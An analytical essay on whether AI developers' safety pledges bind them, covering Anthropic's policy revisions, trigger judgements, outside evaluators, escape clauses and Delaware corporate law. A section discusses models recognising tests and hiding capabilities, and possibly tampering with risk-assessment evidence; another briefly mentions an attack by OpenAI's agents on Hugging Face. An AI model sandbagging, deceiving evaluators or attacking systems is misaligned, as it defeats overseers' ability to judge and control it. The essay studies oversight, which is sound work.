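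Economists often control for general trends, such as the boom in AI investment, by comparing a company with its rivals. OpenAI raised $110 billion that same week, so Anthropic's funding alone would be weak evidence of the revision's effect. But a comparison with rivals can't separate the effect of the revision from that of Anthropic's stand, because the two came within days of each other. Surveys could help by asking recruits and customers about each event separately, though people who approved of the stand might also excuse the revision.

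The episode was also a mild test of reputation, because Anthropic announced the change openly and gave its reasons. Mowshowitz even thanked it for admitting in advance that it wasn't going to keep its promises. A company that reached a trigger and secretly carried on might lose far more staff and customers if they found out. Companies can avoid that risk by amending their promises first, and judging by its sales and cash, doing so did Anthropic little financial harm.

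## Who decides that the trigger has been reached?

A developer can avoid acting on its promise, without breaking or amending it, by never declaring that the trigger has been reached. The developer usually runs the tests itself, and it stands to lose if it concludes that a model is dangerous. In the earlier example, the outsider's 54% estimate of follow-through assumed that the company was 80% likely to declare a trigger that had occurred. If that likelihood were only 30%, the chance of the promised response would fall to about 20%, even though the company would be just as willing to act on any trigger it declared.

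Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy, has described the pressure that the old policy created. Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down once it declared that a model had reached the next thresholds for weapons or for automated AI research. The company's leaders thought models might well get there within two years, and Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the required security ready by then. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. He didn't think this had led the company to make any unreasonable judgement, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

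His solution was to reduce the consequences of declaring that the trigger had been reached. Anthropic now publishes regular risk reports, and a finding of high risk no longer commits it to stop. That should make the reports more honest, but it also weakens the company's commitment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, accept this tradeoff because they think an honest policy is better than commitments nobody will follow. The other option would have been to keep the commitment to stop and let someone who wouldn't bear the consequences of stopping decide whether the risk was high.

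Pressure can influence the decision more when the evidence is ambiguous. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher, a capability that was then one of its thresholds. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, its new policy dropped that threshold. Karnofsky had been pushing for a rewrite for a year, so the timing doesn't show that Anthropic was avoiding a particular result, but it never had to settle whether its models had reached the threshold.

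### What a test can miss

Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones (the numbers are invented). To reduce false alarms, a developer might declare a threshold met only if a second, independent test with the same error rates also flags the model. The share of safe models wrongly flagged would fall from 10% to 1%. But the share of dangerous models missed would rise from 20% to 1 − 0.8² = 36%, because a miss by either test would leave the threshold unmet.

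A more cautious developer would declare the threshold met unless both tests were negative. The table shows the results of applying each rule to 100 models, 20 of which are dangerous.

| Rule | Dangerous models missed, of 20 | Safe models flagged, of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| One test decides | 4 | 8 |
| Declare only if two tests are positive | 7.2 | 0.8 |
| Declare unless two tests are negative | 0.8 | 15.2 |

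The cautious rule is roughly that a company declares a threshold met whenever it cannot rule that out. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026, based on a few days of preliminary results, while it was still testing the model.

Compared with the cautious rule, requiring two positives favours the company and the customers waiting for the model over the people a dangerous model would harm. Suppose the response costs $5 billion whether or not the model is dangerous, and a dangerous model would do $50 billion of harm without the response. Society gains from a declaration if the chance of danger is above 5/50, or 10%. A company that cares about only $6 billion of the harm would make the declaration only if the chance was above 5/6, or 83%. In the table's group of models, the chance of danger is 67% after one positive test and 94% after two, so the company would wait for the second positive. Society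 would gain from a declaration even if the second test was negative, because the chance of danger would still be 31%.

A company can end up with the two-positive rule without choosing it. Researchers naturally check an alarming result for mistakes but accept a reassuring one. If they retest every model that fails and none that pass, and go by the second result, they will miss 36% of dangerous models.

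The drawback of the cautious rule is that a company may have to act for a long time without knowing whether the risk is high. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that the risk of its models helping to make weapons was low. More than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial. A company might keep a software filter in place for years under that uncertainty, but probably not a pause. A promise to act whenever danger can't be ruled out is therefore more believable when the response places little burden on the company.

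### How the wording changes the judgement

Developers have tied their promises to several kinds of trigger, and each leaves something for the company to decide.

| Kind of trigger | Example | What the company can dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | A score for predicting text, favoured by OpenAI in November 2026 | Whether the score reflects danger |
| Leadership's judgement | OpenAI's Critical thresholds | How much evidence is enough |
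| Pace of progress | A doubling, in Anthropic's policy | The normal pace, and what caused the change |
| A rival's progress | The promise to assist in OpenAI's 2018 charter | Whether the rival is close, and whether it deserves help |

Numerical triggers can still be disputed, though they seem harder to argue with than other kinds. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the November statement by Altman and Brockman, proposed shared safety standards. According to Webtekno's *OpenAI, "Yapay Zekâyı Yavaşlatma" Çağrısında Anthropic'e Destek Verdi*, OpenAI favours thresholds based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, conceded that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't capture the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step. Outsiders can't check OpenAI's published figures because the company calculated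 them from private code.

Leaders who rely on their judgement can consider evidence that no single score captures, but an outsider who disagrees with them has no fixed standard to cite.

One of Anthropic's triggers is meant to measure AI's effect on the pace of progress rather than what models can do. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic will treat its threshold for automated research as met if models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires that the company see or expect progress at twice the normal rate, that automated research plausibly caused much of the increase, and that the trend seem likely to speed up further.

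Doubling means making two normal years of progress in one. If better algorithms and more computing power together multiply a developer's effective computing power by 9 in a normal year, doubling would require them to multiply it by 9 × 9 = 81 in one year.

Anthropic revised this trigger twice within five months. In April 2026 it specified that the trigger meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. Its staff had estimated in March that AI already made them about four times as productive, so the company might by then have passed a threshold based on productivity. In July it added that steady or slowing progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Both changes excluded readings that would have made the threshold easier to reach. The changes may well reflect what Anthropic had always meant, and it admits that the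 threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. It invited METR to check, and METR spent 11 weeks examining internal test scores and training data and interviewing staff, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.) METR published its results on 5 November. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

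CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI but called that figure uncertain. METR also cautioned that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR read the report and the policy and concluded that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already. But under the policy, only Anthropic's own determination counts.

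The policy also doesn't specify how sure Anthropic has to be. METR's estimate is just below 2, and its range extends well above and below that. A company would declare the threshold met if it had to act unless it could rule out a doubling, but not if it could wait for clear proof. The result also depends on which earlier pace counts as normal. METR compared recent progress with the period from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy sets the threshold at double the fastest pace that Anthropic sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. If that pace was 20% faster than METR's baseline, the multiple would fall from 1.9 to about 1.6.

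Outsiders can't easily judge for themselves whether a trigger has been reached. Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about the role of AI from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. METR acknowledged that readers would have to rely on its judgement more than they should.

### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if that project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI does. The charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It suggests that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

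Under its charter, OpenAI would have to decide that a competitor was close to building AGI first, and also that the competitor was careful enough and shared OpenAI's values. It could accept the first point and still deny the second. No company is well placed to make that second judgment about a competitor, and the charter names no one else to make it.

The clause was still in OpenAI's charter in April 2026, when Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, found that the charter had not changed since at least March 2019. But OpenAI published new principles that month, and index.vn's *openai updates guiding principles with three key changes since the 2018 version* notes that they don't mention stepping aside for a rival. OpenAI has not announced that any project has met the condition, and no rival appears to have claimed its help. Outsiders should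 probably expect very little from the clause, since the new principles omit it.

### When the other party wanted a judge

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft gave OpenAI the opposite incentive. Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI, so OpenAI stood to gain by declaring that the trigger had been reached, and Microsoft had reason to doubt any such declaration.

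Willison writes that, according to documents reported in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft had defined AGI as systems able to earn the maximum profits that OpenAI's earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified such a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first.

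The panel apparently never had to rule. In February 2026 the companies said the process was unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms. Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI's payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

Microsoft could insist on an independent judge because it had a contract and would lose money if OpenAI declared AGI too soon. The people who would suffer if a developer declared a danger too late have no such contract. Even with excellent lawyers, both companies ended up preferring calendar dates to a judgement about how capable a model was. Dates can't replace a danger threshold, but they can stop a company from putting off the question of whether a model has reached it. Anthropic, for example, has to publish a risk report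 every three to six months.

### Who decides, and who can check

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (the employee in charge of the policy) decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust usually learn of the decision afterwards. OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice of its Safety Advisory Group, and Google DeepMind's 2025 framework relied on internal councils. In each case, the final decision belongs to people who also have to worry about the company's commercial results.

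Anthropic's policy requires an outside review of a risk report only if the report covers a model that the company itself has concluded is past the threshold for automated research, and the public version omits information important for judging the risk. If Anthropic wrongly decides that a model is below the threshold, the policy doesn't require the review that might have exposed the mistake. The trust can ask for a review at any time and has to approve the reviewers, which is a useful safeguard if its members are willing to use it. At least 200 employees also see the unredacted report. Still, Williams and Freund describe the company as "grading its own homework" until wider outside review exists.

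Government institutes can find problems that a developer has missed. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its voluntary agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and Britain's AI Security Institute. The American testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks online. They first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but after further work they combined them with another technique in an attack that worked about half the time. The institutes' findings can inform OpenAI's decisions, but the agreements don't let the institutes declare that a threshold has been met.

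Rivals have a stronger motive to find fault. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*). But the proposal covered only models already on sale, so it would not help with a trigger that a company is supposed to notice during development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

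In September 2026, Amodei proposed giving embedded evaluators permanent employee-level access, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*. Anthropic and OpenAI have since kept their promises to different degrees.

| | Anthropic, October 2026 | OpenAI, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
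| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Narrower questions agreed in advance |
| Contact with staff | Much as with a colleague, apart from a few protected subjects | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before substantive talks with staff it has not approved |
| Publication | No veto, but the company can require narrow redactions | The company can redact confidential information |

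CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic gave METR's team office space, company computers and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have. That access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the design of Anthropic's models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less than METR does; SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of the August risk report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

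Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank cannot choose its examiners or send them away, and a regulator can order it to change its conduct. Anthropic invited METR, which can publish what it finds but cannot order changes. Even so, METR's November report gave outsiders a serious case that the August conclusion was wrong or out of date, which they could hardly have assembled from public information.

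OpenAI's programme is further from what its chief executive promised. According to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), its assessors have no access to Slack, where staff discuss their work, and only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

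Apollo, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, will have six people at OpenAI for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi explains that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can say so. thezvi also points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may turn up evidence about a threshold, but nobody has asked the assessors to say whether OpenAI has reached one.

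Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the terms a retreat from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for outsiders investigating the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The published terms support the researchers' complaint, though they may also have a grievance over their dismissal.

### Models that recognise tests

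Reviewers inside or outside the company find it harder to decide whether the trigger has been reached if a model can tell when someone is testing it. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI may become better able to "detect and manipulate testing", and it wants reviewers who understand how a model can fake good behaviour.

If half the dangerous models in the earlier example recognised both tests and hid what they can do, even the cautious rule would miss 52% of dangerous models instead of 4%. A model that passed both tests would still have a 14% chance of being dangerous, which is above the 10% at which society would want a declaration. A company that had to rule out danger could never do so with these tests, so it would have to treat every model as dangerous.

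Evaluators can look for evidence that is harder for a model to fake, such as what its training rewarded and how it behaved in ordinary work. Apollo plans to examine both at OpenAI but needs the company to provide the records. Anthropic expects that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind its risk assessments, and warns that reviewers would then have to consider whether the models had tampered with the evidence.

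## What do escape clauses and the right to amend do to a promise?

Even after a company declares a trigger, it can use an exception or rewrite the policy to avoid the promised response without breaking its own rules. But economists and political scientists have found that people sometimes keep a promise with a limited exit more reliably than one with no exit.

### When an exit makes a promise stronger

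In *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992), Susanne Lohmann studied a government that hands control of inflation to a central banker. Governments are tempted to create surprise inflation, so it helps to appoint someone who dislikes inflation more than the public does. But such a banker does too little in a severe recession. Lohmann's solution is to let the government overrule the banker, with a penalty for doing so that is more than zero but not prohibitive. In ordinary times, overruling the banker isn't worth the penalty. When a shock is large enough to make it worthwhile, the banker anticipates this and concedes just enough to prevent it, so in the model the government never overrules the banker.

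A chief executive who can overrule a safety officer, but would suffer some embarrassment for it, is in much the same position as Lohmann's government. An outsider who never sees the officer overruled can't conclude that the company follows her real judgment, because she may be softening her advice whenever a pause would be very expensive.

Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner applied similar reasoning to trade in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001). Governments that promise low tariffs can't predict when a domestic industry will press hard for protection. An escape clause lets a government raise tariffs temporarily if it accepts an agreed penalty, such as compensating its trading partners, and then return to the agreement. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, agreements with such a clause last longer, and governments are more willing to sign them.

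The cost of using an escape clause has to be neither too low nor too high. Suppose a company promises to carry out a response every year (all the numbers are invented). The response usually costs $3 billion, but one year in ten it costs $20 billion. Breaking the promise outright would cost the company $8 billion, and nobody would believe the promise afterwards. Without an escape clause, the company keeps its promise until the first $20 billion year, then gives up for good. Over 20 years, it carries out the response about eight times on average.

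If the exit costs $5 billion, the company leaves in the bad years and returns the next year, so it carries out the response about 18 times. If the exit costs $1 billion, the company uses it every year. If the exit costs $10 billion, breaking the promise is cheaper than leaving, so the company behaves as if there were no exit.

If the cost of an exit is well chosen, outsiders also don't have to judge whether the year was really exceptional, because a company won't pay $5 billion to avoid a $3 billion response. They only have to check that it has paid. In Rosendorff and Milner's model, checking this is the main job of a trade institution, which doesn't need to force anybody to pay. But the cost deters a company only if outsiders notice enough of the exits. If they notice only 40% and the company pays only when they notice, the expected cost falls to $2 billion and the company leaves every year.

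The theory of escape clauses fits AI imperfectly. A country that raises tariffs for two years loses some trade but can recover it. An AI developer would use its escape clause when the promised safeguards were most burdensome. That may well be when rivals are closest and its models are most dangerous, so a single lapse could do irreversible harm. Escape clauses make more sense for thresholds where the harm from a mistake could be reversed.

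Unlike an escape clause, an unrestricted right to amend carries no agreed penalty, and the old promise does not resume afterwards. A company that amends its policy may still face criticism, but critics decide how much, and Anthropic's sales and cash reserves showed no obvious damage after its 2026 revision. A two-year delay before new rules take effect, as Kydland and Prescott suggested, would help because a company that reached a trigger during the delay would still have to honour the old promise. Amendments that only strengthen the policy could be exempt from the delay.

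### Anthropic's exits before 2026

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, of September 2023, had a very narrow exception. Anthropic could imagine substantially loosening its restrictions if a clearly bad actor, such as a rogue state, was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent, and if AI could help in the defence. It would do this only in consultation with governments and would disclose the computing power involved as far as possible. A company could not easily have used this exception in secret or to respond to ordinary competition.

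In October 2024, version 2.0 of Anthropic's policy extended the exception to ordinary rivals. The wording is in a footnote to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025). Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic would then be adding little to the danger. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and put significant effort into persuading the American government to regulate.

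These conditions gave companies some reason not to use the escape clause, since a company would not want to tell customers that its products contributed to a serious danger. But the company no longer had to consult a government first, and nobody outside it had to agree that the rival was reckless.

Anthropic also loosened several duties by amending its policy rather than invoking an exception. Version 2.0 removed a requirement for a sixfold buffer between the models it tested and the danger level, and lengthened one of the intervals between full assessments from three months to six. Models that could copy themselves and survive on their own would no longer automatically trigger stronger safeguards, only more testing and faster preparation. In March 2025, Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new safety level by the time it developed models at the level below.

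Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For example, it had found that testing every three months left too little time to improve the tests. But a reader who had relied on the original terms had no say in the changes.

Version 2.1 still required Anthropic to pause in some circumstances. The ASL-3 security standard is meant to stop most thieves other than sophisticated states. If a model needed that standard and Anthropic could not meet it immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If those were not enough, Anthropic had to delete the model's weights. It also had to pause the training of any model at least as capable until it met the standard.

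*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) amended Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company activated ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. Among insiders, the standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated ones working for a state from the threats it covered. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders, so the standard no longer required Anthropic to protect the weights from a skilled engineer who decided to steal them for his own reasons.

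Anthropic argued that the biological and chemical threats behind the standard depended on large numbers of people getting access to an unguarded model. It said people were more likely to get that access through a trick that defeats the safeguards than through theft, and that few employees could steal the weights anyway. That is a reasonable argument, but Anthropic could have made it in March. Because it made the change just before the standard applied, outsiders could not tell whether it had learned something about the threat or had found the old standard too hard to meet.

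### How version 3.0 reversed the default

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, on the grounds that a careful company that stopped alone could make the world less safe. In an appendix, Anthropic kept a duty to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. The terms were the same in July, in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

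| Situation | What has to be true | What Anthropic must do | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic leads | It has a "highly capable" model or will imminently have one, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, as needed, "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead" |
| Competitors are careful | It has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model, or soon to have one, can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, as far as it can tell | Yes, as needed, until it does so |
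| A competitor has a better safeguard | It has "strong evidence" of a significant improvement that it could copy for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to do at least as well | Not necessarily |

Under the older policy, Anthropic had to act unless a rival was reckless. Now it has to delay only if it can show that its rivals are far behind or careful. So if Anthropic doesn't know how advanced or careful its rivals are, it is no longer bound, as it would have been under the older policy.

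Anthropic will often not know whether a competitor will soon develop a highly capable model, or whether all its close competitors are careful. Suppose it has four competitors and is 90% sure of each that it won't soon develop such a model. If the four chances are independent, Anthropic is only 66% sure that none of them will, which is not clear evidence. If it is 80% sure that each of four close competitors is careful, then on the same assumption it is only 41% sure that all of them are. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often have too little information and will have to use its best judgement.

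The first commitment also requires stronger evidence to take effect than to end. Anthropic must have clear evidence of its lead before the duty to delay begins, but the duty ends as soon as the company stops believing the lead is significant. The appendix doesn't require it to announce that it has changed its mind.

The two duties to delay also leave a gap, because neither applies if even one close rival is careless, however dangerous Anthropic's own model may be. This gap follows from the company's argument against pausing alone.

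A model counts as highly capable only if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the company's July models had plausibly crossed it already, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined that the threshold was met. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier it had said that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

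Half of the condition for the first commitment may therefore be met, since the commitment covers models that Anthropic "will imminently develop". But Zinner notes that the company has not said which future models it means or when it expects them. The other half looks hard to satisfy, because a company that has told investors it will lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI can't easily claim clear evidence that no rival is close.

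Anthropic has stated since its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) that it may consider pausing even when the appendix doesn't require it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that on 30 November the company announced a 14-day wait before new models could help improve later ones. Amodei had recommended 60 to 90 days. He said that Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time, but the company has made no promise against shortening it.

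Version 3.4 seems to have been the latest at the end of November 2026. Another may follow, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that Anthropic is considering an update to preserve human control over AI development.

Version 3.0 also moved some of Anthropic's plans into a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which the company does not regard as hard commitments. Anthropic may change these goals, but it says it will try not to make one easier just because it can't reach it, and it keeps old goals in a public archive. One goal from February 2026 was to become at least as good, by 1 January 2027, at finding ways round its own safeguards against biological and chemical weapons as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company finished on 6 October. This is some evidence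 that a company will work towards goals it is free to change, at least when reaching them doesn't require it to hold back a product.

### Exits at other companies

The other large developers also have escape clauses, though in different places. The table describes the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five companies revise their policies often.

| Company | What can release it | Who approves | What it publishes |
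|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | Losing a significant lead, or having a careless close rival | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; the board approves amendments after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The new version, on or before the day it takes effect, with a log of changes |
| OpenAI | A rival's release of a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Company leadership, on the advice of its Safety Advisory Group and under a board committee's oversight; the same process covers amendments | An acknowledgement that it has adjusted its safeguards |
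| Google DeepMind | Other developers' failure to adopt similar protocols, on which its own adoption "may depend" | Internal governance bodies | It aims to inform governments if a model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public |
| Meta | A finding that its model would not "uniquely enable" a catastrophe | Senior leadership | Information about its evaluations, in model cards and research papers |
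| xAI | A change to the test scores that it accepts for release | Staff whom it makes responsible for particular risks | It intends to publish updates to its framework |

OpenAI's competition escape clause comes closest to what the theory recommends. Outsiders can see whether a rival has released a dangerous system, but not whether a rival will "soon develop" one. OpenAI must also remain more protective than the rival, so a careless competitor can't free it completely from its commitment. However, no outsider has to approve OpenAI's use of the clause, and amending the commitment is an easier way out.

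Google DeepMind's escape clause is vaguer, because it doesn't specify which other developers, or how many, must adopt similar protocols. Meta's is harder to notice because it is part of the condition that triggers the commitment. If a rival had already released a model that could help someone cause the same catastrophe, Meta could conclude that its own model did not uniquely enable it. The commitment would then not apply, so Meta would have no exception to announce.

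Anthropic has the clearest amendment procedure of the five, but the procedure has become slightly weaker. Under version 2.1, the company had to publish a new policy before any changes took effect. Since version 3.0, it can publish the policy on the day the changes take effect, so the public may get no advance notice.

### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defends version 3.0 partly by arguing that the policy was always open to revision and that one of its purposes was to inform regulation. The older texts support the first point. Every version since 2023 has had a procedure for changes, and in version 2.1 Anthropic called its approach "iterative". But Anthropic also wrote in that version that it would look for ways to "improve and strengthen" its framework, which would not lead most readers to expect it to drop the central commitment.

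The second point has weaker support. In version 2.1, Anthropic said the policy's first purpose was to serve as an internal operating procedure, and its next was to inform the public of the company's "plans and commitments". Anthropic only hoped that the policy would serve as a prototype for other companies and potentially inform regulators. People who read the policy mainly as a statement of what Anthropic would do were reading it as the company had described it.

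Critics such as Habryka say staff presented the policy as binding. We can't tell from the published documents what employees said in private, but the documents make these accounts easy to believe. Version 2.1 opens by describing the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Even in 2026, Anthropic's log of changes described the 2024 revision as maintaining that commitment. Williams and Freund, who are sympathetic to version 3.0, also read the earlier versions as committing the company to pause.

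Anthropic and some of its critics have made the old promise sound firmer than it was. In version 3.0 of its policy, the company wrote that it had previously promised acceptable safeguards "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same". But since 2024 a footnote had allowed it to lower those safeguards if a rival behaved recklessly. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy instead of using that exception, acknowledging that the situation it feared had not yet arisen.

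Other critics go too far when they argue that a promise its maker can amend at will was never a commitment. To amend its promise, Anthropic needed its board's approval, had to consult the trust and had to publish the change. Karnofsky also says he felt pressure to find that models were below the thresholds, which would make little sense if the promise had no force. The promise evidently influenced the company for more than two years, although the company could drop it with little difficulty when it expected the burden to become too great.

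The dispute continued into November. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi recounts how Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, listed version 3.0 among the reasons to doubt the company. Amodei replied with a list of decisions that had been costly for Anthropic, including its delay of the Mythos model and its clash with the American defence department. thezvi agrees that they were costly but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Even if Amodei is right about all of them, they are evidence of what Anthropic's leaders care about, and they don't restore a promise that would also bind less careful leaders.

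The candour that Williams and Freund value in version 3.0 helps outsiders, who might otherwise plan around a pause that never comes. But that doesn't mean Anthropic had to drop the promise. It could have kept the duty to pause and made the escape clause harder to use, for example by requiring itself to name the reckless rival, publish its reasons and get the trust's consent.

Version 3.4 already requires the trust's consent when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk. But the board can remove that requirement by amending the policy, and it only has to consult the trust to do so.

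## Can a company bind its own future decisions?

A board can drop a pledge to pause by amending the company's safety policy, so a board that distrusted its successors might try to make the pledge irrevocable. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both incorporated in Delaware, where courts have been reluctant to let one board take decisions away from the next.

### Limits in Delaware law

Under Delaware's corporation statute, the board directs a company's business unless the statute or the company's charter provides otherwise. The state's Supreme Court relied on this rule in *Quickturn v. Shapiro* (1998). Quickturn was fighting a hostile takeover and had a poison pill, a device that makes a takeover ruinously expensive unless the board cancels it. The directors expected the bidder to try to replace them, so they adopted a rule that would stop new directors, for six months, from cancelling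 the pill to benefit the bidder. The court struck the rule down because it would have kept newly elected directors from using an essential power.

In *Omnicare v. NCS Healthcare* (2003), the directors of a struggling pharmacy company had agreed to a merger and promised to hold a shareholder vote on it whatever happened. Two shareholders who held most of the votes had promised to vote for the merger, so its approval was certain. Then a rival made a better offer. The court ruled three to two that the arrangement was unenforceable, because the directors had left themselves no way to withdraw if their duty to shareholders required it.

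A board resolution that declared a pause pledge irrevocable would be much like Quickturn's rule. Later directors could repeal it, and a court would probably let them. Ordinary commercial contracts do bind later boards. For example, Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon run until 2036, and a new board can't escape them by changing its mind.

Before going public, the investment bank Moelis & Company agreed to obtain its founder's written consent for 18 categories of decision. In *West Palm Beach Firefighters' Pension Fund v. Moelis* (2024), a Delaware judge held that the agreement was a way of governing the company rather than a commercial deal, and that such far-reaching restrictions belonged in the charter. Delaware's Supreme Court reversed the ruling in January 2026 because the challenge had come too late, but by then the legislature had already changed the law.

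Since August 2024, a Delaware company has been able to sign a contract with a current or prospective shareholder promising to avoid specified actions or to get somebody's consent before taking them. The company must receive something in return that its board considers sufficient. The contract can't contradict the charter or include anything that a charter could not lawfully contain, and directors still owe their usual duties to the company and its shareholders.

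An AI developer could use this law to make a pledge much harder to drop. It might sell a few shares to a safety nonprofit and promise not to release a model past a capability threshold without the nonprofit's consent. A later board could not cancel the contract alone, and the nonprofit could ask a court to enforce it. The developer could also write the duty into its charter and give a special class of shares a veto over changes. The parties to either arrangement could still agree to end it. But the company could not end it alone, so outsiders would have to ask whose consent it needs and what might persuade them to give it.

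### Who can stop or restart Anthropic

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic also warns investors that this purpose may lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* Directors who paused would therefore have a good defence if shareholders complained about lost profits.

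The same duty would be hard to use to force a pause. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing requirement, which excludes people harmed by a dangerous model unless they own shares. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At Anthropic's offer price of $83, a campaign group could qualify with about 24,100 shares. But a court would accept any informed and disinterested decision that a person of sound judgement could have made.

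Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust to give its public purpose more weight. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes a body of five trustees who have no financial interest in the company, serve renewable one-year terms and choose their own successors. The trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors, but Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, points out that one of the four appointments needs additional approval. The trust can therefore choose only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

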